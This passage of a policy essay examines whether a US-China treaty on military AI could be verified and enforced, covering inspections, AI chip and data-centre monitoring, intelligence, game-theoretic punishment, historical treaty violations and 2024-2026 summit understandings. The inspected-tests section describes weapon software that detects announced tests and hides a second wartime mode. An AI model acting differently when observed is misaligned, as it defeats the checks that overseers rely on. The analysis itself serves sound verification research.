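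Checking such limits would reveal oversized drones, large launchers and exercises with too many aircraft in the air. But the limits would not cover autonomy, so a country could obey all of them with a completely autonomous force. Some would also be easy to evade. A bigger battery can lengthen a drone's range, and two permitted swarms launched side by side may work as one forbidden swarm. A total ban on small armed drones would be harder to evade, but armies would have to give up their remotely piloted drones as well. Altmann thinks a complete ban on armed uncrewed vehicles would have been best for verification, but says it is too late because so many countries own them.

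Governments have used this approach successfully with other weapons. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles, because a rule that applied only to those with nuclear warheads would have been harder to check. Under the treaty on conventional forces in Europe, governments exchanged photographs of their weapons and data such as the calibre of a tank's gun. None of these treaties tried to control autonomy.

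Large uncrewed ships and submarines are better candidates than quadcopters, since each side has fewer of them and would find them harder to hide. CNAS proposes rules for how autonomous ships should behave near other vessels. A rival navy could see whether a ship kept its distance without inspecting its software. Such rules could prevent a collision in peacetime, but watching a ship follow them would not show what it was programmed to do in war.

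### Inspected tests

Inspectors could also watch weapons tests. They might ask an operator to withhold permission to attack and see whether a drone still attacked a dummy target. Observers at military exercises could look for swarms with very few operators. Gubrud and Altmann think a government would struggle to hide the large-scale testing that powerful autonomous weapons need.

The Bakhmut story, if true, suggests that smaller tests are much easier to hide, since the public did not hear about that one for two years. Developers can also do some testing in simulation. Software can also behave differently during a test that inspectors have announced. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars that detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly until they were over. A drone could similarly comply with the treaty on a test range but contain a second mode for war.

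A device on the weapon could monitor its software continuously and alert inspectors to every update, which would make the software harder to change after a test. But armies update software for many innocent reasons, and CNAS warns that if one side made a routine improvement just before a conflict, the other could mistake the alert for a sign of cheating. Engineers could also build the requirement for human approval into a chip that no update can rewrite. Inspectors would then have to check that nobody had replaced or bypassed the chip.

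European governments have long observed one another's military exercises under the now-defunct treaty on conventional forces and the Vienna Document, which Altmann described as still valid in 2024. Those observers checked conventional forces, and nobody has yet adapted the practice to autonomy. Continuous software monitoring needs further technical work, and the US and China would both have to accept a foreign device on weapons they might soon use.

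### Monitoring chips and data centres

Much of the recent technical work on AI treaties concerns the specialised chips that companies use to train the largest models. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check how a country uses these chips. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The others rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Together they could show whether a data centre had trained the model its owner declared, and whether other large data centres were operating in secret. Many of the technical tools do not exist yet, or nobody has tested them against a determined cheater.

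These methods suit very large training runs, but training a drone's vision model takes far less computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a strict draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring.

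If a vision model performs 100 billion calculations to process an image and needs three times as many to learn from it, training it on a million images, 100 times each, takes 3 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸ = 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations. That is about 1/300 of the amount that would trigger monitoring, even under this strict draft. A single H100, a powerful Nvidia data-centre chip, could do the work in roughly a day. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of such chips for months, and acknowledge that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military purposes.

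A secret facility for training drone software would also be very hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that outsiders can detect most data centres with the power of 10,000 H100 chips, mainly because satellites can see their cooling equipment. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel. With 100, the facility fits into a 12-metre container. These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the facility. If a government were, outsiders could not rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), inspectors would probably know about the large clusters under an agreement but might not know about small secret ones.

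Once the model is trained, it no longer needs a data centre and can run on a cheap computer like the one in the Molniya. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer chips from their analysis and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

Drones could in principle carry their own monitoring equipment. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie consider fitting military systems with devices that verify how their chips are used. They point out that a country could switch off the verification and break its promise at any moment, although the arrangement might last if both sides wanted it to and could respond in kind. A stronger version would block forbidden actions, but few generals would trust a weapon containing a blocking device that their enemy had helped to design.

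Chip monitoring is more relevant to the large general-purpose models that help analysts search intelligence data, because it could reveal a secret project to train one. It would help much less in checking a ban on using AI to locate leaders, since a violation may be just a few questions to a permitted model. To see those questions, inspectors would need access to some of either government's most secret computers.

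Parts of this approach are already in use or close to it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video inspection of data centres as relatively established. It also describes two newer methods: demanding at short notice that a customer return some chips, and measuring how quickly a chip responds to a trusted server. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Both methods help establish where a chip is, but neither shows what it is doing. Export controls would be a useful trial for an AI treaty, as the paper suggests, but a limited one, because a seller can impose conditions on a customer that a rival power would not accept.

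### Intelligence gathering

Each government will spy on the other with or without a treaty, so using that intelligence to check compliance adds no security risk. Coe and Vaynman find that most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Talks to freeze strategic missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made it possible to count missile silos from space.

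Satellites can also detect drone factories, launch vehicles and large exercises. To learn what the software does, an intelligence agency needs a spy, a hacked network or a captured weapon. Ukrainian investigators learned a lot from the wrecked Molniya, but they were lucky that nobody had encrypted its memory. A wreck is also available only after someone has used the weapon.

Intelligence agencies make mistakes in both directions. American agencies missed much of Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 war, then wrongly concluded in 2002 that Iraq was still pursuing weapons of mass destruction. Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel, which led to some of the most important discoveries in between. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are. Far fewer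 people would need to know about a hidden setting in an existing drone than about a new autonomous weapon, which many engineers and testers would have to know about.

The United States would probably need more inspection than China, and China would have more secrets to lose from it. Chinese analysts can follow the Pentagon's rules and its quarrel with Anthropic in the press, while Americans have no comparable view of the Chinese military. During the Cold War, American officials believed that their open society put them at a similar disadvantage against the closed Soviet one, so they pressed for inspections that Moscow resisted.

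### Combining the methods

Several imperfect methods together can be much better at detecting violations than one alone. Suppose authorisation records would catch 30% of violations, observed tests 20% and intelligence 40%, and each works independently. The chance that all three miss a violation is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 34%, so the chance of detection is about 66%. In the worked example, that would be enough for two evenly matched countries but too little for a leading country that needed 80%.

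But a government can evade more than one method with a single deception. If it kept its autonomous drones in an undeclared warehouse, they would have no glass boxes and would never appear at an observed test. Only intelligence could then find them, so the chance of detection would fall to 40%, which is too low even for evenly matched countries.

The third premise is therefore a strong argument against a treaty that bans possessing autonomous weapons, because a country can keep the forbidden software ready and install it when war begins. It is a weaker argument against a treaty that regulates each attack, since sealed records could provide evidence without revealing much about the weapon. However, the other side would learn of a violation only after the attack, and perhaps only after the war.

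## Whether cheating could be punished, and what past treaties show

The fourth premise is that violations would go unpunished even if inspectors detected them, because neither Washington nor Beijing could respond in a way that hurt the other more than cheating had helped it. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Ikle, 1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it also expects the consequences to outweigh its gains.

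### What a response has to do

Iklé separated responses that restore the military balance from responses that punish, a distinction Roberts (2001) revisits in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”* The injured country restores the balance by building the weapons it would have had without the treaty. It punishes by going further, for instance with a build-up large enough to leave the cheater worse off than before. Restoring the balance alone is a weak deterrent, since the cheater gains if undetected and ends up roughly where it started if caught.

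The scores from the earlier example show how much depends on the response. Each country gets 3 if both keep the treaty, 4 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 2 if its cheating leads back to an arms race. Let d be the chance that the other country detects a violation, and r the chance that it then responds. If the response only restores the balance, cheating is worth on average:

4(1 − dr) + 2dr = 4 − 2dr

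Cheating is worth less than 3 only if dr is above 0.5. Several detection methods together might give a 66% chance of detection, and the other country would then have to respond about three times out of four. If it punished the cheater, cutting the cheater's score to 1 instead of 2, cheating would be worth 4 − 3dr, and responding about half the time would be enough. Punishment can also make up for poor inspection. When the chance of detection is only 40%, punishment still deters if the chance of a response is above 83%, while restoring the balance never does, because cheating is worth 3.2 even if a response is certain.

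But a country that punishes cheating must spend more on defence and risk fiercer competition, which Iklé called a "double sacrifice". Governments may also be slow to accuse another country of cheating. Michaela Dodge, who co-wrote the case against any AI treaty with China, argues in *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) that leaders who have presented a treaty as a success do not want to tell voters it has failed.

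Allies may not believe the accusation either. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union and its partners of using chemical and biological weapons, known as "Yellow Rain", in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. It could not make a convincing case, and Roberts writes that many friendly governments came to distrust American evidence. An accusation about drone software would be even harder to prove in public, because the accuser would have to show the code and might have to reveal how it obtained it.

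### Gray's paradox

Colin Gray, the strategist who co-founded Dodge's institute, thought arms control had a deeper problem than weak penalties. In *House of Cards* (Gray, 1992) he described an "arms control paradox", in which serious agreements are "achievable only between states who do not need them" (quoted in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018). Countries need limits most when they think they may fight each other, but that is also when they most want useful weapons and distrust each other's promises. Once they stop expecting a war they can agree easily, but by then they have much less to fear from each other's weapons.

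Gray had made part of this argument in a 1982 essay, reprinted in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Gray, 2026). He attributed the Soviet-American competition to geopolitical and ideological antagonism, and thought the phrase "arms race" had misled Americans into treating weapons as a system that negotiators could control with little regard for politics. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) applies the argument to China. He argues that Beijing is arming to displace the United States as the leading power, and so will not trade those arms for a stability that preserves American leadership.

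The paradox is hard to test because a defender of Gray can say that rivals did not really need a treaty that worked, and that one that worked imperfectly was never a serious agreement. It also leaves out that two governments preparing to fight may both want to avoid an accidental war, which gives them a reason to cooperate. CNAS counts several Cold War treaties between Washington and Moscow as successes despite their hostility. Sibylle Bauer, who discusses the paradox in a survey of conventional arms control, considers arms control still useful, perhaps because it now covers much more than weapons limits, including exchanges of information.

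### German rearmament under Versailles

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, heavy artillery, military aircraft and chemical weapons. It also banned the navy from having submarines. Article 205, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control*, allowed Allied inspectors to go "to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they thought desirable.

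German liaison officers often blocked or delayed the Allied inspectors who checked compliance with the Treaty of Versailles, and German companies moved forbidden work abroad. Krupp's designers called their tanks "tractors". According to Koch and colleagues, almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base in the Soviet Union, and by 1934 the parts for 12 submarines were in Kiel, ready for assembly.

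The Allies knew about some of this and tolerated it. They withdrew the army inspectors on 31 January 1927 with several disputes unsettled. Marshal Ferdinand Foch announced that Germany had fully met its obligation to disarm. Time's *Momentous Transition* commented, "That is not true." The League of Nations took over responsibility for investigating violations and did nothing.

After Hitler repudiated the military clauses of the Treaty of Versailles in 1935, Britain signed a new naval agreement that let Germany build a much larger fleet, and Germany broke that agreement too. It declared the battleship Bismarck at 35,000 tons, but the ship displaced 41,700, or 19% more. A British naval officer who had helped negotiate the agreement called the good faith of the signatories the "principal safeguard" against such cheating. Dodge reports that the Admiralty grasped the true figure only after sinking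 the Bismarck.

Philip Noel-Baker, a British campaigner for disarmament, wrote that inspection lapsed after 1925 because "there was no general will to enforce it", not because enforcement was difficult. The case is the best historical support for the fourth premise. But the victors imposed the treaty on Germany, and most Germans never accepted it, whereas the United States and China would sign by choice. The limits also did some good while the Allies enforced them. Koch and colleagues find that no single violation in the 1920s had a dramatic military effect, though together the violations prepared the way for Hitler's forces. They also report that Germany cut its army to the legal size after the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr. Shuster's *German Disarmament After World War I* also notes that the Allies could be effective when they were united and backed their demands with sanctions.

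### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germs and toxins as weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, hiding much of it inside a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States publicly said it suspected the real cause but could not prove it. The full scale of the programme became clear only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, acknowledged the programme in 1992, and Russia agreed to exchange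 visits with Britain and the United States. The arrangement collapsed within a few years, before the visitors had seen Russia's military laboratories.

The Soviet Union faced almost no penalty for about two decades of cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States, which had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, did not restore the balance by making them again. In 2001 it rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections, partly because inspectors might expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories.

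Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, compare autonomous weapons with biological agents because both can be developed with civilian equipment. Without inspectors, a treaty on autonomous weapons could fail as the ban on biological weapons did. Cheating may be easier to detect, however, because an army that wants to rely on autonomous drones has to train with them and may leave wreckage when it uses them, whereas the Soviet Union could benefit from having biological weapons without ever using them.

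### The INF Treaty and the Krasnoyarsk radar

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991. Inspections continued for another ten years and then ended, as the treaty provided.

In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty with a new cruise missile, after raising the matter privately for at least a year. The commission that the treaty had created for such disputes did not meet about this one until 2016. Russia denied the accusation and, by the State Department's account, expanded the forbidden activity. The United States kept to the treaty's limits for five years after its public accusation, then withdrew in 2019. It withdrew partly because of Russia's violation, but President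 Trump also objected that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build the missiles it banned.

Dodge treats the episode as typical of a democracy that hopes for the best and fails to prepare for anything else. The slow response supports the fourth premise, but the treaty had already removed an entire class of missiles, and the United States made its accusation more than 25 years after the signing. Few people would call a US-China treaty with that record a failure. The timing fits Gray's thesis fairly well, because the two sides signed the treaty as the Cold War was ending and it broke down as relations became hostile again.

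One Soviet violation did end in compliance. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward, because a radar deep inside the country could help guide missile defences. In 1983 American intelligence discovered a large one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. For more than six years, Washington demanded that Moscow dismantle it. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and later took the radar down.

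Dodge attributes this to political change in Moscow under Mikhail Gorbachev and gives American pressure little credit. Koch and colleagues, writing for the same institute, think American persistence mattered too. They add that allies doubted how serious the violation was and would probably have given up if they had been parties to the treaty. A treaty between only two countries therefore has a small advantage, since the injured country can respond without anyone else's agreement.

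### The ban on blinding lasers

A 1995 protocol to the CCW forbids laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. It provides for no inspections or penalties. American and Chinese engineers had both worked on such lasers, yet both governments later joined the protocol, and there has been no confirmed use in battle since.

CNAS attributes the success of the ban on blinding lasers partly to the fact that armies lost hardly any military advantage, since they may still use "dazzlers", lasers that blind an enemy soldier temporarily. The rule is also simple, and it depends on what a weapon is designed to do rather than on technical details that might soon change. Horror at the injury helped too, although CNAS remarks that it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him.

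The protocol shows that Washington and Beijing can accept the same binding limit on a weapon and apparently keep to it without inspectors. It is weak evidence against Gray's argument, because neither country needed the weapon. It is no evidence on whether cheating could be punished, because there has been no violation to punish.

### American and Russian nuclear forces after New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Russia refused inspections before suspending its participation in 2023. When the Senate was considering the treaty, the State Department argued that Russia would hesitate to cheat because the United States could quickly load extra warheads onto its missiles and bombers. Dodge complains that the United States never loaded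 them.

Yet Drozdenko (2026), in *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*, notes that Russia kept observing the numerical limits after the suspension. The American ability to add warheads may have been enough to deter Russia from exceeding them. Trachtenberg, however, suggests that Russia may already have added warheads, which nobody could rule out once inspections had stopped.

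In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep the limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Trump told a reporter the offer "sounds like a good idea to me", but apparently did not reply before the deadline, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. On the day the treaty expired, he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Africanews' *US Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires* (2026) reported that negotiators had agreed to start talks quickly and that Russia was willing to respect the old limits for a time. Wan and colleagues, who did their research in April 2026, saw "no successor in sight".

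The United States wants China in a new agreement, although Trump said in January that he would also make a deal with Russia alone. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Shen, a Chinese official, blamed Washington for worsening the arms race and urged it to accept the Russian offer. Chinese negotiators considering a treaty on military AI would have seen Russia stop inspections with little penalty and the United States decline a temporary freeze.

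### Which cases people remember

These examples are not a fair sample of arms control. Koch and colleagues chose four disputes in which a party undoubtedly cheated, and they acknowledge that this might skew their results. They reply that agreements nobody has ever violated are rare, but perfect compliance is a demanding test. Most governments obey the ban on chemical weapons, and Syria's use of them does not make the ban worthless.

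Treaties that work also attract little attention, which can make treaties in general look less effective than they are. The Seabed Treaty has prohibited nuclear weapons on the ocean floor since 1972, and few people have heard of it because no government is known to have put any there. It is doubtful that any government badly wanted to, however, and this introduces the opposite bias. Governments prefer to sign treaties that require little of them, so a high rate of compliance may show only that they promised to do what they would have done anyway.

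Even when a government gives up something useful, it is hard to show that the law was the reason. Germany murdered people with poison gas during the Second World War but did not use it against enemies who could retaliate with gas. The 1925 Geneva Protocol forbade gas warfare, but fear of retaliation explains this pattern better than respect for the protocol does. CNAS also lists cases of restraint without a formal agreement, and concludes that legal status has "little to no bearing" on whether restraint lasts. This probably understates what a treaty can do. Fear of retaliation can restrain governments only if they know what the other side will treat as a violation, and CNAS acknowledges that a written agreement can settle that.

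A treaty's design also matters. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. They count 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade. They think verification becomes possible when rivals are highly vulnerable to each other but have some mutual trust, which partly supports Gray's argument. An overall success rate for treaties would therefore be a poor predictor of whether a particular one succeeds.

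### Three possible bans on military AI

CNAS's criteria are more useful for a forecast. They come from a study by Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre, who had earlier led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09. Lamberth and Scharre first ask whether governments want a limit. That depends on how horrific or destabilising a weapon seems and on its military value, which matters more than any other factor in the study. They then ask whether a limit could work, which is more likely if the line is clear, armies can comply in wartime, rivals can see whether they do, and few countries need to take part.

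The ratings below apply these criteria to three possible bans. They are judgements, and Scharre and Lamberth do not score the bans themselves.

| Criterion | Autonomous weapons that target people | AI that decides on a nuclear launch | Decapitation-capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low military value | Mixed | Good | Poor |
| Seen as horrific or destabilising | Good | Good | Mixed |
| Clear line | Mixed | Good | Poor |
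| Armies can comply in war | Mixed | Good | Poor |
| Rivals can check | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Few countries needed | Poor | Good | Mixed |

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would require the United States and China to give up less than a ban on all autonomous weapons would. A war over Taiwan would depend heavily on ships, aircraft and missiles, which both sides could still attack with autonomous weapons. But drones that hunt soldiers would be valuable during a landing, and the Bakhmut account suggests that armies at war will at least try them.

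The line between targeting vehicles and targeting people is also less clear than it sounds, because people ride in trucks and tanks. CNAS finds that governments kept to complete bans better than to rules that allowed a weapon against some targets but not others. Early limits of this second kind, on submarines and bombers, collapsed in wartime. A rule that let drones attack tanks but not people could collapse too. Many countries can make such drones, so even if the United States and China both obeyed a treaty, their soldiers would still be exposed to other armies' drones. The landmine and cluster munition treaties show that many states can still ban a weapon without the largest powers.

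A ban on letting AI decide on a nuclear launch scores best. Few leaders would want to hand over that decision, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and keeping a person in charge sacrifices no advantage in battle. Neither side could see inside the other's command system, but each has strong reasons of its own to comply. Like the ban on blinding lasers, this one is feasible largely because states give up little by accepting it. A rule that also kept AI out of early warning, or out of the advice a president receives, would reduce the danger more but score much worse.

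Decapitation-capable AI scores worst. The software has many other uses in intelligence, so there is no clear line, and an army could hardly stop using it when a war began. Leaders have a personal reason to fear it, but CNAS's history of the crossbow suggests their fear may not be enough to make a ban hold. The crossbow let a commoner with little training kill an armoured knight or even a king. Popes condemned its use against Christians in 1097 and 1139, probably in part because it threatened the social order. Rulers disliked it too, but they added crossbowmen to their armies because it worked. The narrow promise suggested earlier, not to attack certain leaders whatever the means, would score better than a ban on the software.

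### What Washington and Beijing could do to each other

Software makes cheating easier, but it also lets the other side respond faster. When Russia broke the INF Treaty, the United States would have needed years to build and deploy missiles of its own. If China activated forbidden software in its drones, the United States could load similar software into its own drones within days, provided it had the software ready. China's advantage would then be brief, which would make cheating in peacetime less tempting.

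The honest country would have to develop and test the software beforehand, and its rival might take this for preparation to cheat. A treaty could allow research and forbid only deployment, which would let each side respond quickly to a violation but also break out of the treaty quickly.

Each country could also punish cheating economically, because China still needs advanced chips and American industry depends heavily on Chinese rare earths. Iklé expected sanctions to work better against cautious governments than against adventurous ones. But the United States already restricts chip sales to China, and it can't threaten a penalty it has already imposed. If a treaty gave China access to rented computing power, as in the bargain discussed earlier, the United States could threaten to withdraw it.

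Fast retaliation may punish a mistake. CNAS recounts that Hitler at first held back from bombing British cities because he feared Britain would bomb German cities in return. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake, and Britain retaliated. A malfunctioning drone could similarly look like a deliberate violation, which is another reason to set up the channel that Qi suggests.

None of these penalties would do much to deter a government that kept to the treaty until the first day of a war. It would already have accepted sanctions and heavy losses as the price of fighting, and its enemy could do little more than activate the same kind of software. The fourth premise is convincing for that sort of violation but weaker for cheating in peacetime, when both governments would still have trade and future agreements to lose. Even then, the INF case suggests that a response could take years.

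## What Washington and Beijing have agreed instead

The two governments have not tried to negotiate a treaty on military AI, but their leaders reached several non-binding understandings between November 2024 and November 2026. The leaders first addressed nuclear weapons, then arranged talks and a way to communicate about accidents. The latest understanding, on military decisions in general, is known mainly from an American official's television interview.

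### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

The Biden administration hoped for a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in California in November 2023. Biden's aides said afterward only that his national security adviser would keep talking with Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* suggests several reasons for China's caution. The two countries had hardly discussed military AI before. The United States had already promised, in its 2022 nuclear policy, to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions, so it was offering nothing new in return. Chinese officials may also have thought less of the idea because a rival proposed it, a bias known as reactive devaluation.

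Xi agreed a year later, on 16 November 2024, when he met Biden in Lima. According to the White House, the two presidents affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and said their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Beijing's written summary of the meeting included the same commitment on nuclear weapons.

The Lima statement is narrower than the earlier American promise. In 2022 the United States said it would keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions. Those actions include the warning a president receives beforehand and the launch afterwards. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself. If an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles and a president with ten minutes to respond ordered a launch, that would be consistent with the Lima statement,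 because a human made the decision. The American wording would also have called for human involvement in producing the warning.

Neither government has explained publicly how it carries out the statement, and outsiders cannot check. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2025) urged Trump and Xi to have their officials work out implementation and verification, and to bring in the other nuclear powers. France and Britain have already made similar statements.

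### Talks and a channel for AI incidents

The Biden administration held only one official session of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. When Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, China raised AI as a possible area of cooperation. The leaders did not discuss it in depth, and no talks had followed by early May 2026, according to CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler. Later that month Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to "launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI", as Xiao and colleagues put it. Stanford University's DigiChina project refers to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, its introduction to specialists' answers about the summit.

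The two sides agreed on more details during Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese text. They agreed to establish an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November. They also agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Separately, their militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on "crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible".

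*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that the White House also used the phrase "bilateral communication channel", so there is little doubt that both governments agreed to one. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, found no major breakthroughs at the summit. But it quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the military and working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized".

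The Chinese text does not define an AI incident. The term could cover a company's AI agent breaking into a foreign network, a military drone attacking the wrong ship, or both. Stokes and Remler ask what should happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collides with a ship from the other. Under the September agreements, either the AI channel or the military one might handle that, and officers dealing with a collision would need to know in advance which to use. The militaries had agreed only to conclude their memorandum, and the text does not mention AI in connection with it.

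If the channel covers military accidents, it could do much of what Qi Haotian proposed by letting each side quickly find out whether a dangerous anomaly was real. To use it well, a government would have to admit that its own weapon had malfunctioned, and the other would have to believe it. The other government would also have to answer, and in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary.

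### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC what they had agreed about military AI. The fullest version of his remarks is in a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said the presidents' shared position was that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later in the interview said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

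Neither government appears to have published a text of this understanding. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

The official Chinese account is much more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". He is describing what they should do about all AI, not something they have agreed. The account does not mention military decisions or the exchange planned for November. The Chinese foreign ministry's version does not describe a specific safety mechanism either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

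Trump gave yet another account of the agreement. The Russian state news agency Sputnik quotes him telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to draw up safety rules for AI together. At the summit the day before, he had opposed global rules that might stifle the technology. The two positions are compatible if he wants only Washington and Beijing to write the rules, but his remarks to reporters were about AI safety in general.

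Bessent was probably describing something the leaders did discuss. Xi's public remarks also suggest this, and Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that a Chinese arms-control official had promoted "human-centered military artificial intelligence" earlier in the year. Xi would have given up little by agreeing. But the evidence for a specific military pledge comes only from the American side, and from a treasury secretary, who does not command forces or negotiate arms control. If China later denied having accepted any limit on its operations, Washington could not cite a Chinese statement to the contrary, as it could after Lima.

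On the same day in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin that does have a published text. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders say that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration does not mention AI, though they could easily have added the Lima sentence on human control and had Russia join it. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable for the dialogue, and that Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

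The declaration also calls "respect for immunities of State officials" of paramount importance. The clause concerns courts, mainly the International Criminal Court, and would protect officials from prosecution there but not from military attack. Trump accepted it ten months after American forces seized Nicolás Maduro for trial in the United States, though Washington had long refused to recognise Maduro as Venezuela's president.

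### What "major" and "involved" leave open

Bessent's statements differ in scope. If humans must take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, the rule covers every choice of target and would ban autonomous weapons, such as drones that pick their own targets. If humans need only be involved in launching a "major military operation", the rule would hardly affect these weapons, because a commander could order the operation and let thousands of drones choose what to attack.

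"Major" could refer to the number of weapons, the number of deaths, the importance of the target or the risk of a wider war, and these measures can conflict. One missile fired at a president is a small operation by the number of weapons but a very large one by its consequences. A patrol by a few drone ships is minor by any of these measures until one of the ships fires on a foreign vessel. The word may therefore exclude the local accidents that are most likely to start an unintended war.

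"Involved" is just as open to interpretation. It could describe a person who studies each target for an hour, approves a long list of them in seconds, watches a drone and is ready to stop it, or launches it and leaves. Xi's phrase, "under human control", is stronger, because someone can be involved in a decision without controlling it. Nobody has published a Chinese translation of "involved", so it isn't clear that the two leaders meant the same thing.

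According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Xinhua's English reports still use "AI". Superintelligence usually means a system far more capable than any human. Bessent was almost certainly using the word for AI of every kind, but a rule about superintelligence, taken literally, would not cover the cheap image-recognition software in a drone.

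The table gives separate assessments of a narrow and a broad version of the understanding on operations described earlier. The narrow version requires a person to be involved in launching a major operation, while the broad version requires this for every military decision that AI makes.

| Operation | What people decided | Narrow version | Broad version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of Maduro, January 2026 | Whom to seize, and the raid itself | Allowed | Allowed |
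| Strike on Ali Khamenei, February 2026 | Whom to attack, and when | Allowed | Allowed |
| American strikes in Iran on targets that Maven suggested, 2026 | What to shoot, according to Admiral Cooper | Allowed | Allowed, if a quick approval counts |
| Bakhmut drones, 2024, if Kokhanovskyy's account is true | Where and when the drones would search | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Molniya drone in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026, if the Ukrainian findings are right | Which petrol station to attack | Allowed | Unclear |

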